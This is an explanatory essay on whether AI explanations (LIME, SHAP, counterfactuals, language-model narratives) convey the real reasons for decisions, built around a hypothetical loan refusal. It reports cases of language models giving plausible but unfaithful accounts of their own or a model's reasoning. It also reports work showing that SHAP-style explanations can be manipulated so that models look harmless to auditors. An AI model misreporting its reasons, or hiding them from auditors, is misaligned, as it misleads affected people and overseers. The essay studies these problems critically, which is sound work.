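# Can AI explanations convey the real reasons for a decision?

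## What would it take for an AI system to communicate its reasons?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies methods for finding out why an AI system produced a particular output. Early systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a program built in the early 1970s to diagnose blood infections, worked from rules that people had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Many of the systems that now score loan applications, read scans or answer questions learned their behaviour from data and contain no such list. Their explanations have to be produced another way, so they may not match how the system reached its output.

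*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses Steve, whose loan application is rejected by a model. Suppose he has a low income and high debt, and the bank offers him three explanations.

One form of explanation is a list of weighted factors, called a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. A loan applicant might see +0.135 next to his income. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use that figure as their example of a value that no ordinary applicant can interpret or compare with the next one in the list. Less visibly, the ranking can vary with the method used and understate a factor's influence. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from a public set of 32,581 loan applications and computed the contributions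 with SHAP and LIME, the two most popular methods. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten factors but disagreed about the order. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. SHAP also ranked a past default sixteenth of seventeen inputs, because the lender's own loan grade already reflected it. An applicant whose old default had lowered his grade would therefore see almost no weight given to the default itself.

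The bank can replace the bare numbers with ordinary English by passing the list to a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one such text for Van den Bulck and colleagues, telling an applicant that he wanted 48 months to repay where approved applicants averaged about 18, and that his credit history had counted in his favour. Steve could follow that, but a text like this might misreport the attributions. Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the attributions for a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and purpose all raised the risk, but according to the attributions all three lowered it. The text also left out the size of the loan, which had the largest attribution, nearly three times the next largest.

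That is one audited case with a tiny model, and Pratama and Tseng say it gives no failure rate. Larger models copy more reliably. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, found that GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always kept the right top factors when the prompt supplied the ranking. Without the ranking, the factors they chose generally matched the scoring model poorly. Van den Bulck and colleagues tried five language models and still found plausible but false statements, more often for some social groups than for others, though a more faithful model closed that gap. A written explanation is therefore at best as accurate as the ranking it is based on.

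The bank could also hand over all the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations. These would be accurate and complete, and anyone who ran them on Steve's application would get the same refusal. But Pratama and Tseng's model combines 1,650 decision trees with a neural network and uses a second network to merge the scores, so nobody could follow a decision by reading its parameters. Babic and colleagues imagine a child who, when a parent asks him to explain why he threw a rock at a window, describes how he moved his left arm. The parameters would likewise describe how the refusal was calculated without explaining why Steve was refused.

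### What a trained model is, and what a post-hoc explanation adds

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often a great many. Its designers choose the form of the function, the examples it will learn from and the measure of error. A training procedure then works through the examples (here, past applications together with whether each borrower repaid) and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Pratama and Tseng trained their model on 26,064 applications, of which about 22% had ended in default, and kept the other 6,517 for testing. The model flags anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 0.362, a cut-off calculated from the training data to give the best balance between catching defaulters and sparing good borrowers. Nobody wrote down a rule such as "refuse people whose debts exceed half their income". The finished function treats applicants in a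 definite way, so in that sense a rule exists, but its designers didn't choose that rule and couldn't state it.

An interpretable model is simple enough that its own calculation serves as the explanation. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. In Pratama and Tseng's test, the logistic regression made more errors than the complicated model. It wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers and missed 473 defaulters, while the complicated model wrongly flagged 40 and missed 364. One dataset cannot show that the gap is always this wide, but a lender looking at those figures will want to keep the complicated model and explain its decisions another way.

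The usual route is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or model produces after the original model has given its output. LIME, for instance, takes the bank's model and Steve's application and builds a simple linear model that also refuses Steve. The bank then reports the simple model's weights to him, perhaps as the rise in income that would have got him the loan. The simple model is called a surrogate model because it imitates the complex one and stands in for it as an explanation. Babic and colleagues point out that another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, since a linear model can match the complex one closely only around a particular case. The surrogate gives the same result for Steve as the bank's model, but it may reach that result in a different way.

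A proxy explanation fits an AI system's output, but nobody has shown that it states what produced that output. The term overlaps with "post-hoc", which describes where an explanation came from and when. A post-hoc explanation can still be true, as when someone correctly remembers why she turned down an invitation last week. An explanation stops being a proxy when there is evidence that it matches the process behind the output. Babic and colleagues doubt that explanations from LIME and SHAP ever meet that standard, and call them rationalisations.

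### Faithful or plausible, motivating or normative

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the faithfulness of an explanation with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

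*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example of a plausible explanation that misleads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the dominant factor, without mentioning race or marital status. The researchers then changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same. The model reversed its prediction. Most readers would have accepted the explanation about occupation, and it would have misled them about the second case. Because both attributes changed at once, the example cannot show which of them mattered. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, and their general finding is that models' explanations of themselves do help people predict what the models will do.

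Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be how the model reasoned. Showing the explanation to more people would not expose the error. They argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, since anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Because any explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses something, they also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

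Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the real reasons for a decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes this as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests, whose results vary by task and model. Plausible explanations are much easier to get. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that a common training method, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model, may make language models' explanations more plausible at the expense of faithfulness.

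The other distinction, between normative and motivating reasons, comes from the philosophy of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates it with a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, a consideration that counts in favour of a decision whether or not anyone acts on it. But she introduces the tax because it will help her husband's company, which makes low-sugar drinks. That is her motivating reason, the consideration on which she decided. If she tells parliament that she did it for the children, she misreports why she decided, even if everything she says about obesity is correct.

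A bank can be in her position without any corruption. If people with high debts default more often, Steve's debt is a normative reason to refuse him. It is the motivating reason only if it determined the score. (A model has no motives in the ordinary sense; for now, "motivating" means only that the consideration determined the output.) If something else determined the score, such as the purpose of the loan, a letter about debt would give him a normative reason that played no part in the decision. Babic and colleagues base their case against LIME and SHAP on this distinction. They argue that such methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most.

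### Four tests

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to state what Steve's bank would have to give him. Its account of the refusal has to pass four tests:

1. Truth. The account is true of what produced this decision.
2. Comprehension. The person who receives it can understand it.
3. Relevance. It bears on whether the decision is right.
4. Openness. If the person rebuts it, the decision can change.

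An account that passes all of these tests is communicable reasoning. It gives the considerations that produced the decision in a form the recipient can follow, assess and dispute. The tests are a working standard rather than a consensus.

Truth is the hardest requirement to check, but some stated reasons can be tested directly. If a language model rejects a candidate because the profile gives no date of death, a researcher can add one and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using six small open models and questions with several candidate answers. When three of the models chose among four candidates, adding the missing fact shifted the choice towards the rejected candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The other three showed no significant effect, and neither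 did the first three when they chose among six candidates. In that six-candidate run, even an irrelevant sentence shifted the choice more when it was added to the profile the model had given a reason for rejecting than to one it had never mentioned, so some of the apparent response to the missing fact may come from any edit to that profile. The experiment supports little more than the conclusion that the stated reasons had some effect on some of the models' choices.

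To understand the explanation, Steve only has to follow it well enough to notice, say, that the bank has the wrong figure for his debt. He doesn't need the algebra. He can't check the figure from the parameters and can barely do so from the list of weights, which is the whole appeal of the paragraph.

An account of a decision can be true and clear without being relevant. Pratama and Tseng's applicant had an estimated default probability of 0.94, and the limit was 0.362. A letter giving those two numbers would be accurate and easy to understand, but it would give the applicant no way to judge the refusal. A relevant account may also reveal a flaw in the decision rule. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors and then marks patients down by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. The detail about the car is highly relevant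 to a patient because it shows that the rule is wrong.

An explanation can be true, clear and relevant without being open. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States but has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact bars it from admission. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B attributed the refusal to the assets and cited the correct regulation. If the family relied on this explanation, brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V examined seven sets of rules, drawn from benefit eligibility and computer access control. In six of them, when several independent reasons applied, naming only one correct reason almost never told the person enough to reverse the refusal. But in 92 to 99% of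 refusals with more than one reason, the strongest language models named enough of the reasons that some change to the facts they named would reverse the outcome.

Steve may be in the same position. If his income and his debt are each enough for the bank to refuse him, the bank can truthfully cite the debt, and he can clear it and still be refused. This also complicates the check on truth, because removing a real reason may not change the decision. Steve might also complain that the bank counted one of his debts twice. He would then need contestability, the power to dispute the grounds of a decision and have it changed if they are wrong. He can't get that from the letter alone, however it is worded, because someone at the bank must have the authority to review the refusal and reverse it.

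Some authors, including Babic and colleagues, reject the test of truth altogether and hold that a sound justification is enough. This creates a practical problem for Steve. If his debt didn't affect his score, he can disprove everything the bank told him about his debt, and whatever did affect the score will still be there when he reapplies.

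## Do AI systems have reasons at all, and do people do any better at stating theirs?

A bank can tell Steve the real reason it refused him a loan only if there was one. On one view there wasn't, because a trained network's outputs have causes but no reasons. Steve's debt changes his score as rain raises a river, and nobody would call the rain the river's reason for rising. A loan officer who refuses him over the same debt takes it to count against the loan, because she thinks that people who owe a lot often fail to repay. The network only multiplies and adds, and on this view no step in that arithmetic amounts to treating the debt as a point against him.

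This conclusion follows only if having a reason requires taking something to count in favour of what one does, and if no amount of calculation adds up to doing that. The second condition is harder to defend, since no single cell in the loan officer's brain takes anything to count against Steve either. Anyone who thinks she has reasons and the network doesn't must say what she can do as a whole that the network can't. The most likely answer is that she can reconsider. If Steve shows her that she counted one debt twice, she can see that her reason for refusing is weaker than she thought, whereas a credit model needs someone to correct the figure and run the model again.

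Even the word "causes" is disputed. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, and that explanations of their outputs are therefore not causal. On that view, Steve's debt relates to his score roughly as the side of a square relates to its area. But the bank's computer is a physical machine that processed his application on a particular day, and on either description Steve wants to know how his score depended on his debt.

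### Zerilli's argument from the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its matter and the laws of physics (the physical stance), from how its parts function together (the design stance), or from the assumption that it is a rational agent (the intentional stance). Someone taking the intentional stance lists the beliefs and desires the thing ought to have and works out what a rational agent with them would do. In Dennett's usual example, someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win and knows the rules can rank its twenty or thirty legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four. If this works better than studying the circuits, Dennett sees no further question about whether the computer really has those beliefs and desires.

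In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli uses Dennett's idea to defend post-hoc explanations. He claims that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from an explanation that tracks the system's behaviour and cites something like beliefs and goals. The explanation can leave out most of the calculation and needn't mirror the rest.

Zerilli's argument has four steps, and it begins with parity between people and machines. When a machine takes over a parole officer's job, it should be held to the same standards as the officer unless there is some special reason against it. We judge officers by reasons stated as beliefs and goals. Zerilli adds that brains and neural networks are opaque in the same way, since even a complete description of either would not let anyone understand how it reached a decision.

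He then argues that such explanations are good enough by themselves, because they are brief and support predictions. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. It could publish brain scans of its members taken during the vote, but residents would learn more from hearing that the council wanted to protect local recreation areas and believed the ban would do so. Predictions also help test the explanation, because if the council really acted on those grounds, the same grounds should lead to the same result when the situation recurs. Prediction alone is not enough, since someone could simulate an official perfectly without understanding any of her decisions.

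The third step applies the intentional stance to a network that scores prisoners for parole from 80 inputs. The inputs act as its beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it learned in training as its background beliefs. Suppose it learned that only offences rated above 8 on a ten-point scale and committed by people over 21 signal high risk. Anyone who knows this can predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence rates a 7. Zerilli points to a risk tool used in the United States that drew on 137 variables, though researchers could predict its scores from little more than age and previous convictions. He concedes that the network's "desire" is trivial, since it is just to assign scores.

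Finally, Zerilli argues that existing methods already produce explanations of this kind. Researchers used one such method, LIME, on a network trained to tell wolves from huskies and found that it was relying on snow, because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The network's reason can be stated as the belief that snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject that belief without seeing the network's calculations.

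Zerilli allows some exceptions. A model's explanation may correctly link asthma to recovery from pneumonia, but a doctor could not judge the model's advice without knowing that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. One of his own examples raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose a model scores prisoners on criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation cites race instead. He calls this explanation misleading to a degree but still valuable if it predicts the scores. Yet he also requires that the factors in an explanation were "in fact operative", and race was not. A prisoner who relied on this explanation would dispute a variable that the model never used.

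### Why a reason must also be a cause

Donald Davidson's 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* argues that a reason explains an action only if the reason caused the action. A person can know she has a good reason to do something and still do it for a different reason. The finance minister who taxed sugary drinks to help her husband's company knew that the tax would reduce obesity, but that knowledge did not cause her decision.

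The same condition separates a faithful explanation of why the bank refused Steve a loan from one that merely fits the bank's decisions. If the purpose of his loan determined his score, and people who borrow for that purpose usually have high debts, a letter blaming his debt would predict most of the bank's refusals, but the bank would still refuse him after he paid the debt off. Explanations that cite a correlated factor tend to fail this way when someone changes only that factor.

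A fact can cause a decision without being the reason for it. If Steve's debt had too many digits for the bank's form and the software refused him by default, the debt would have caused the refusal without being the ground for it. But we can apply Davidson's condition without deciding whether networks have reasons in the full sense. Someone who thinks a network's decisions have only causes can still insist that an explanation name the right causes.

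### How well people know their own reasons

Zerilli's standard for accuracy is that a model's explanations should predict its behaviour at least as well as officials' stated reasons predict theirs. He sees no basis for thinking that they would do worse. That standard may be low, because Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements.

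In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, researchers pretending to run a consumer survey asked shoppers to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that none of the shoppers mentioned position when they gave reasons for their choices, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from their general ideas about what would plausibly cause a choice. If so, people's explanations of their choices are accurate when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

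The stocking experiment is a better test of whether people know the causes of their choices than of whether they know their reasons. The pairs were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them, and no shopper would offer a pair's position as a reason to choose it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the case because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Earlier critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and found that its subjects had some access to their own mental processes.

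Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested individual explanations more directly. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps that people mentioned only in a later interview, the total was no more than 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% at the time.

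Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between participants' explanations of their real choices and of the swapped ones. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, which can't have produced the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman, so some explanations still included real reasons. According to a report in The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap and kept quiet.

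*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments involved quick choices with nothing at stake. A loan officer applying written criteria to a file may know her reasons much better, but none of the experiments tested that. They do show that people can sincerely give a confident, detailed explanation that is false.

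### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that because human decisions are also opaque, we should demand less transparency from machines. They say that people who want to inspect a network's inner workings are demanding something that no human official provides. They quote a researcher who says that much of a human credit decision comes from the first few seconds and from how much the lender likes the applicant. Steve's loan officer could dislike his unshaven face and still sincerely give "high debt" as the reason on the form. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* also cites research which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, and notes that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent to support it.

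Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want the standard to depend on the stakes rather than on whether a person or a machine decides. They think the kind of reasons people give each other would often be enough. A motorist might learn, for example, that she would have paid the lowest premium if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. In 2018 a House of Lords committee took a stricter view, holding that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life was unacceptable unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation.

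People seem to demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, as Bonezzi (2022) and his colleagues found in three experiments. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the team attributes this difference to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. That belief would not justify demanding more transparency from algorithms.

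In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard charge to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. He rejects the second. He argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe, whereas AI systems learn from different data for different purposes and change quickly. Their hidden processes may therefore discriminate in ways that nobody has seen before and that plausible explanations would conceal.

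Hill's argument depends on human hidden processes being more uniform and less dangerous than those of AI systems, which he asserts without measuring. Even if he is right, the danger might call for more testing of the model rather than better explanations to each applicant. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

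### What happens after someone gives a reason

The philosopher Uwe Peters disputes that people and networks are equally opaque. He accepts that psychologists have shown people are often wrong about their reasons, but argues that human decisions may still sometimes be more transparent. He also argues that people commit themselves to a reason by stating it. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, people will criticise her for inconsistency, so she has an incentive to decide later cases as she said she would. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons. Even if she made up the reason for the first rejection, it may become the real basis of her later decisions.

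Later experiments on choice blindness give him some support. When researchers showed participants the same pairs of faces again, those who had explained a swapped choice tended to pick the face they had defended. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people about which policy they had favoured, and many then argued for the opposite policy. Their change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

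Methods such as LIME have no comparable effect on the model they explain. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation that cites age because the two correlate in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a person who had cited age would tend to start relying on it. He warns that people may trust a machine's explanation because they assume the machine will stand by its reasons, as they would assume of a person. But in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he argues that explainable AI can supply public justifications for opaque outputs in science.

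The regulative argument is weaker for decisions already made. If the loan officer refused Steve because of his appearance and wrote "high debt", her letter is false, however carefully she weighs debt from then on. Steve still benefits, because he can pay off the debt, come back and hold her to what she wrote. The argument also depends on people keeping to their stated reasons fairly often. Peters infers that they do from how rarely anyone accuses them of inconsistency, but an applicant who sees only his own file can hardly notice that the bank treated someone else differently. Peters knows of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

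### Institutions, and whether a model could be held to its reasons

Another reply, from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, is that the double-standard argument compares one mind with one network and so ignores the social and institutional side of human reasoning. A loan officer works under lending rules and a supervisor, and a judge gives reasons that a higher court can examine. These checks can catch errors that the officer and the judge would not find by introspection.

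Zerilli and colleagues had already questioned how much these checks achieve. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and groups may accept very poor justifications. In one experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger skip a photocopier queue if she added that she had to make copies, though Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that an informal queue is not a committee. They also point out that a person deciding alone lacks these checks, so the comparison shows an advantage of groups over individuals rather than of people over machines.

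Institutions can also check a network. Da Silva makes this reply to Maclure about medical AI, arguing that administrative bodies can evaluate systems that nobody can explain. Maclure's argument therefore depends on the further premise that institutions can't do for a model what they do for an official. A review panel can do some things better with a model, such as rerunning Steve's application a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with an officer. But if the panel relies on the written explanation, that explanation has to be faithful. Otherwise, the panel may examine Steve's debt carefully and miss the fault.

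An institution could also supply part of what Peters finds missing in machines. A model would meet his regulative condition only if its stated reasons affected its later decisions and someone could object when they didn't. Peters thinks that giving an explanation this much control would make a complex model less accurate and eventually redundant, since the explanation would already contain the rules for deciding. That follows only if the explanation determines every output, and a bank could impose a looser constraint. If it told Steve that his debt was the obstacle, it could rerun his application once he had paid it off, and send any second refusal to an employee with the authority to approve the loan. The bank would then be making the commitment, and customers and regulators can hold it to account.

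A language model is more like the recruiter, because text it has already written can influence what it writes next. An engineer could store its explanations and supply them with each new case, but experiments would have to show that they changed its decisions. Even if the model followed its earlier reasons consistently, a lapse would not embarrass it as it would the recruiter, so the bank would still have to watch for and correct inconsistencies.

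## How do the standard explanation methods work, and why are they called proxies?

A panel reviewing Steve's refusal would probably begin with a software-generated explanation. The best-known methods for generating one are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation. They run the bank's model on altered versions of Steve's application and record how the result changes, so nobody has to follow the model's calculation.

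### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For Steve, the procedure would go like this:

1. Describe his application as a row of switches, one for each factor. A switch is on if the factor has Steve's value and off if it has some other value. (In a text, switching off means deleting a word. In a photograph, it means greying out a patch.)
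2. Turn off random sets of switches to make thousands of altered applications.
3. Run the bank's model on each of them and record its output.
4. Give each altered application a weight that shrinks with its distance from Steve's. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a handful of factors, so that the weighted sum of its squared errors is as small as possible.

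Steve then receives the weights of the linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues used this procedure to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 altered inputs.

They also acknowledged two limits. If the model's output curves sharply even close to Steve's application, no straight line will describe it, and there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggested measuring how well the line fits and telling the user. The second limit comes from the switches. If a model classes sepia photographs as "retro", no list of important patches can explain that, because the colour is in all of them.

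### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. Here the players are the factors in Steve's application, and the winnings are the amount by which his probability of refusal exceeds that of a reference applicant. Let v(S) be the model's output when the factors in the set S have Steve's values and the rest have reference values. The Shapley value of factor i is

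φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of factors and the sum runs over every set S of the other factors. The second bracket is the change in the output when factor i goes from its reference value to Steve's. The first bracket is a weight. If the factors switch to Steve's values one at a time in random order, it gives the chance that exactly the members of S have switched before i does. The Shapley value is therefore the factor's average effect over all possible orders.

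Lundberg and Lee showed that if an explanation gives each factor one number and adds the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The total must equal the model's output (local accuracy). An absent factor must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination with other factors, its number must not fall (consistency).

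An exact calculation needs v for every set of factors, and 17 factors form 131,072 sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed a method of estimation called Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does but with different weights.

Most models also can't accept a blank, so the method has to fill in values for the factors outside S. The common version uses other people's values and averages the results, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues explain in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). For example, it pairs Steve's income with other applicants' debts, even if no one could have that combination.

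### Two models with the same explanation

In this example, a model uses only income and debt to give each applicant a probability of refusal, and the bank turns down anyone above 0.40. The reference applicant has a decent income and modest debts. The table shows the outputs of this model and a second one for four versions of Steve.

| Factors with Steve's values | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
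| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Debt only | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Two factors can be switched in two orders, and the Shapley value gives each order equal weight. In the first model, Steve's income adds 0.10 if it switches first (from 0.20 to 0.30) and 0.45 if it switches second (from 0.25 to 0.70), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. His debt adds 0.05 if it switches first and 0.40 if it switches second, which gives 0.225. The two values add up to 0.50, the full difference between Steve and the reference applicant.

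In the second model, income adds 0.275 and debt adds 0.225 in either order. The Shapley values are the same as in the first model, so Steve would get the same explanation from both.

Suppose he pays his debt down to the reference level. Only his income still counts against him, which puts him in the "income only" row. Under the first model, his probability of refusal falls to 0.30 and he gets the loan. Under the second, it falls to 0.475 and the bank refuses him again. If he had predicted the new probability from the explanation, by subtracting 0.225 from 0.70, he would have been right about the second model and wrong about the first.

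The two models refuse him for different reasons. In the first, low income alone adds 0.10 and high debt alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.35 appears only when he has both problems. A loan officer who reasoned this way would say she could accept either problem but not both. The Shapley formula splits the 0.35 equally between income and debt, so the explanation doesn't show that the combination is most of the reason. In the second model, the combination adds nothing, and each problem is enough for a refusal by itself.

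Many other models would give Steve the same two Shapley values. Once the top and bottom rows of the table are fixed, these values depend only on the gap between the two middle rows, which is 0.05 in both models. The ambiguity grows with the number of inputs. Günther and colleagues' count of equations and unknowns implies that, for a model with 17 inputs, the SHAP values give 17 equations for 131,071 unknown averages. A bank could report the effect of each combination of inputs separately, but 17 inputs form 136 pairs and many more groups of three or more.

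### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells Steve what would have had to be different for him to get the loan. In the strict version, this is the smallest change to his application that would flip the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed such explanations in relation to European data protection law, as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

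This does better than SHAP on the two models in the table. Steve would learn that less debt would have got him the loan under the first model, and that he needed both less debt and more income under the second. Anyone with access to the model can confirm such a statement by running the changed application, so the statement is exact.

A counterfactual explanation can still leave out a good deal. Under the first model, the bank could tell Steve about his debt and never mention that a higher income would have worked equally well, or that the problem was the combination of the two. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the bank compares a dollar of debt with a dollar of annual income. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, the programs that generate counterfactuals search nearby applications until they find one with the opposite result, rather than solving for the smallest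 change. Steve might therefore have got the loan with a smaller change than the one in his letter.

### What makes them proxies

Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, they say, people need a simpler "explanation model", which they define as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". LIME also fits that definition. By their inventors' own account, both methods produce an approximation of the calculation used to refuse Steve, so their explanations are proxies unless someone shows that the approximation matches the calculation.

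Ribeiro and colleagues did try to show this by training models that used no more than ten words to classify any product review, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. But the models were simple enough to read directly. For a model as complicated as Pratama and Tseng's, there is no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Lundberg and Lee relied partly on user studies showing that SHAP agreed better with human intuition than earlier methods did, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

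Some of what these methods produce is true. An exact Shapley value is a true average, and a checked counterfactual is a true statement about the model. They count as proxies because a person could know either one and still not know what produced the refusal, as the table shows for the Shapley values.

### Disagreement and manipulation

The methods can also conflict with each other, and LIME's own results can conflict when the width of its neighbourhood changes. For the first model in the table, a very narrow neighbourhood makes the version of Steve with both factors switched off count for almost nothing. The fitted line then passes through the other three outputs, with weights of 0.45 for income and 0.40 for debt. If the neighbourhood is so wide that all four versions count equally, the weights are 0.275 and 0.225, the same as the Shapley values. The narrow line correctly predicts that Steve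 would get the loan if he paid off his debt, but it gives an applicant with neither problem an impossible refusal probability of −0.15. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's inventors chose how much each version counts by rule of thumb.

Günther and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2022), among others, for the finding that different explanation methods tend to give widely different results. Pratama and Tseng's LIME and SHAP rankings are an example. LIME's random sampling adds more variation. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

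Both lists could be correct even though they disagree, because a slope close to Steve's application and an average over comparisons with other people are different quantities. But the bank's letter to Steve would present either list as "the main reasons for our decision", and a bank that can choose the method can pick whichever list it is more comfortable giving him.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that the provider of an explanation, such as a dishonest bank, can also fool methods of this kind. An example from Günther and colleagues shows how this is possible with SHAP. Suppose that income and savings always rise together in the bank's records. SHAP still runs the model on imaginary people with a high income and no savings. No real applicant is like that, so the bank can set the model's output for such people however it likes. This lets it change the explanations that real applicants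 receive without changing any real decisions. Later work found that developers could build a model so that its explanations always look harmless, and that auditors struggle to check explanations after the fact.

### What a recipient can infer

Better algorithms might reduce the disagreement and make cheating harder, but they would not remove the problem in the table, where the SHAP values were exact and the bank was honest. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved impossibility theorems about feature attribution in general. According to Günther and colleagues, this work shows that attributions often fail as tests of the decision function's properties. One such property is whether Steve would get the loan if he paid off his debt, and in the table the same attribution goes with opposite answers. These theorems cover only feature attribution, but in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki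 and Wang (2026) prove a different limit on completely faithful explanations of every kind.

Günther and colleagues ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the decision itself. They start with all the models the bank might be using, given what the recipient already knows. The decision to refuse Steve rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. Ruling out a few isn't enough, because the remaining models might still treat everyone else in any way at all.

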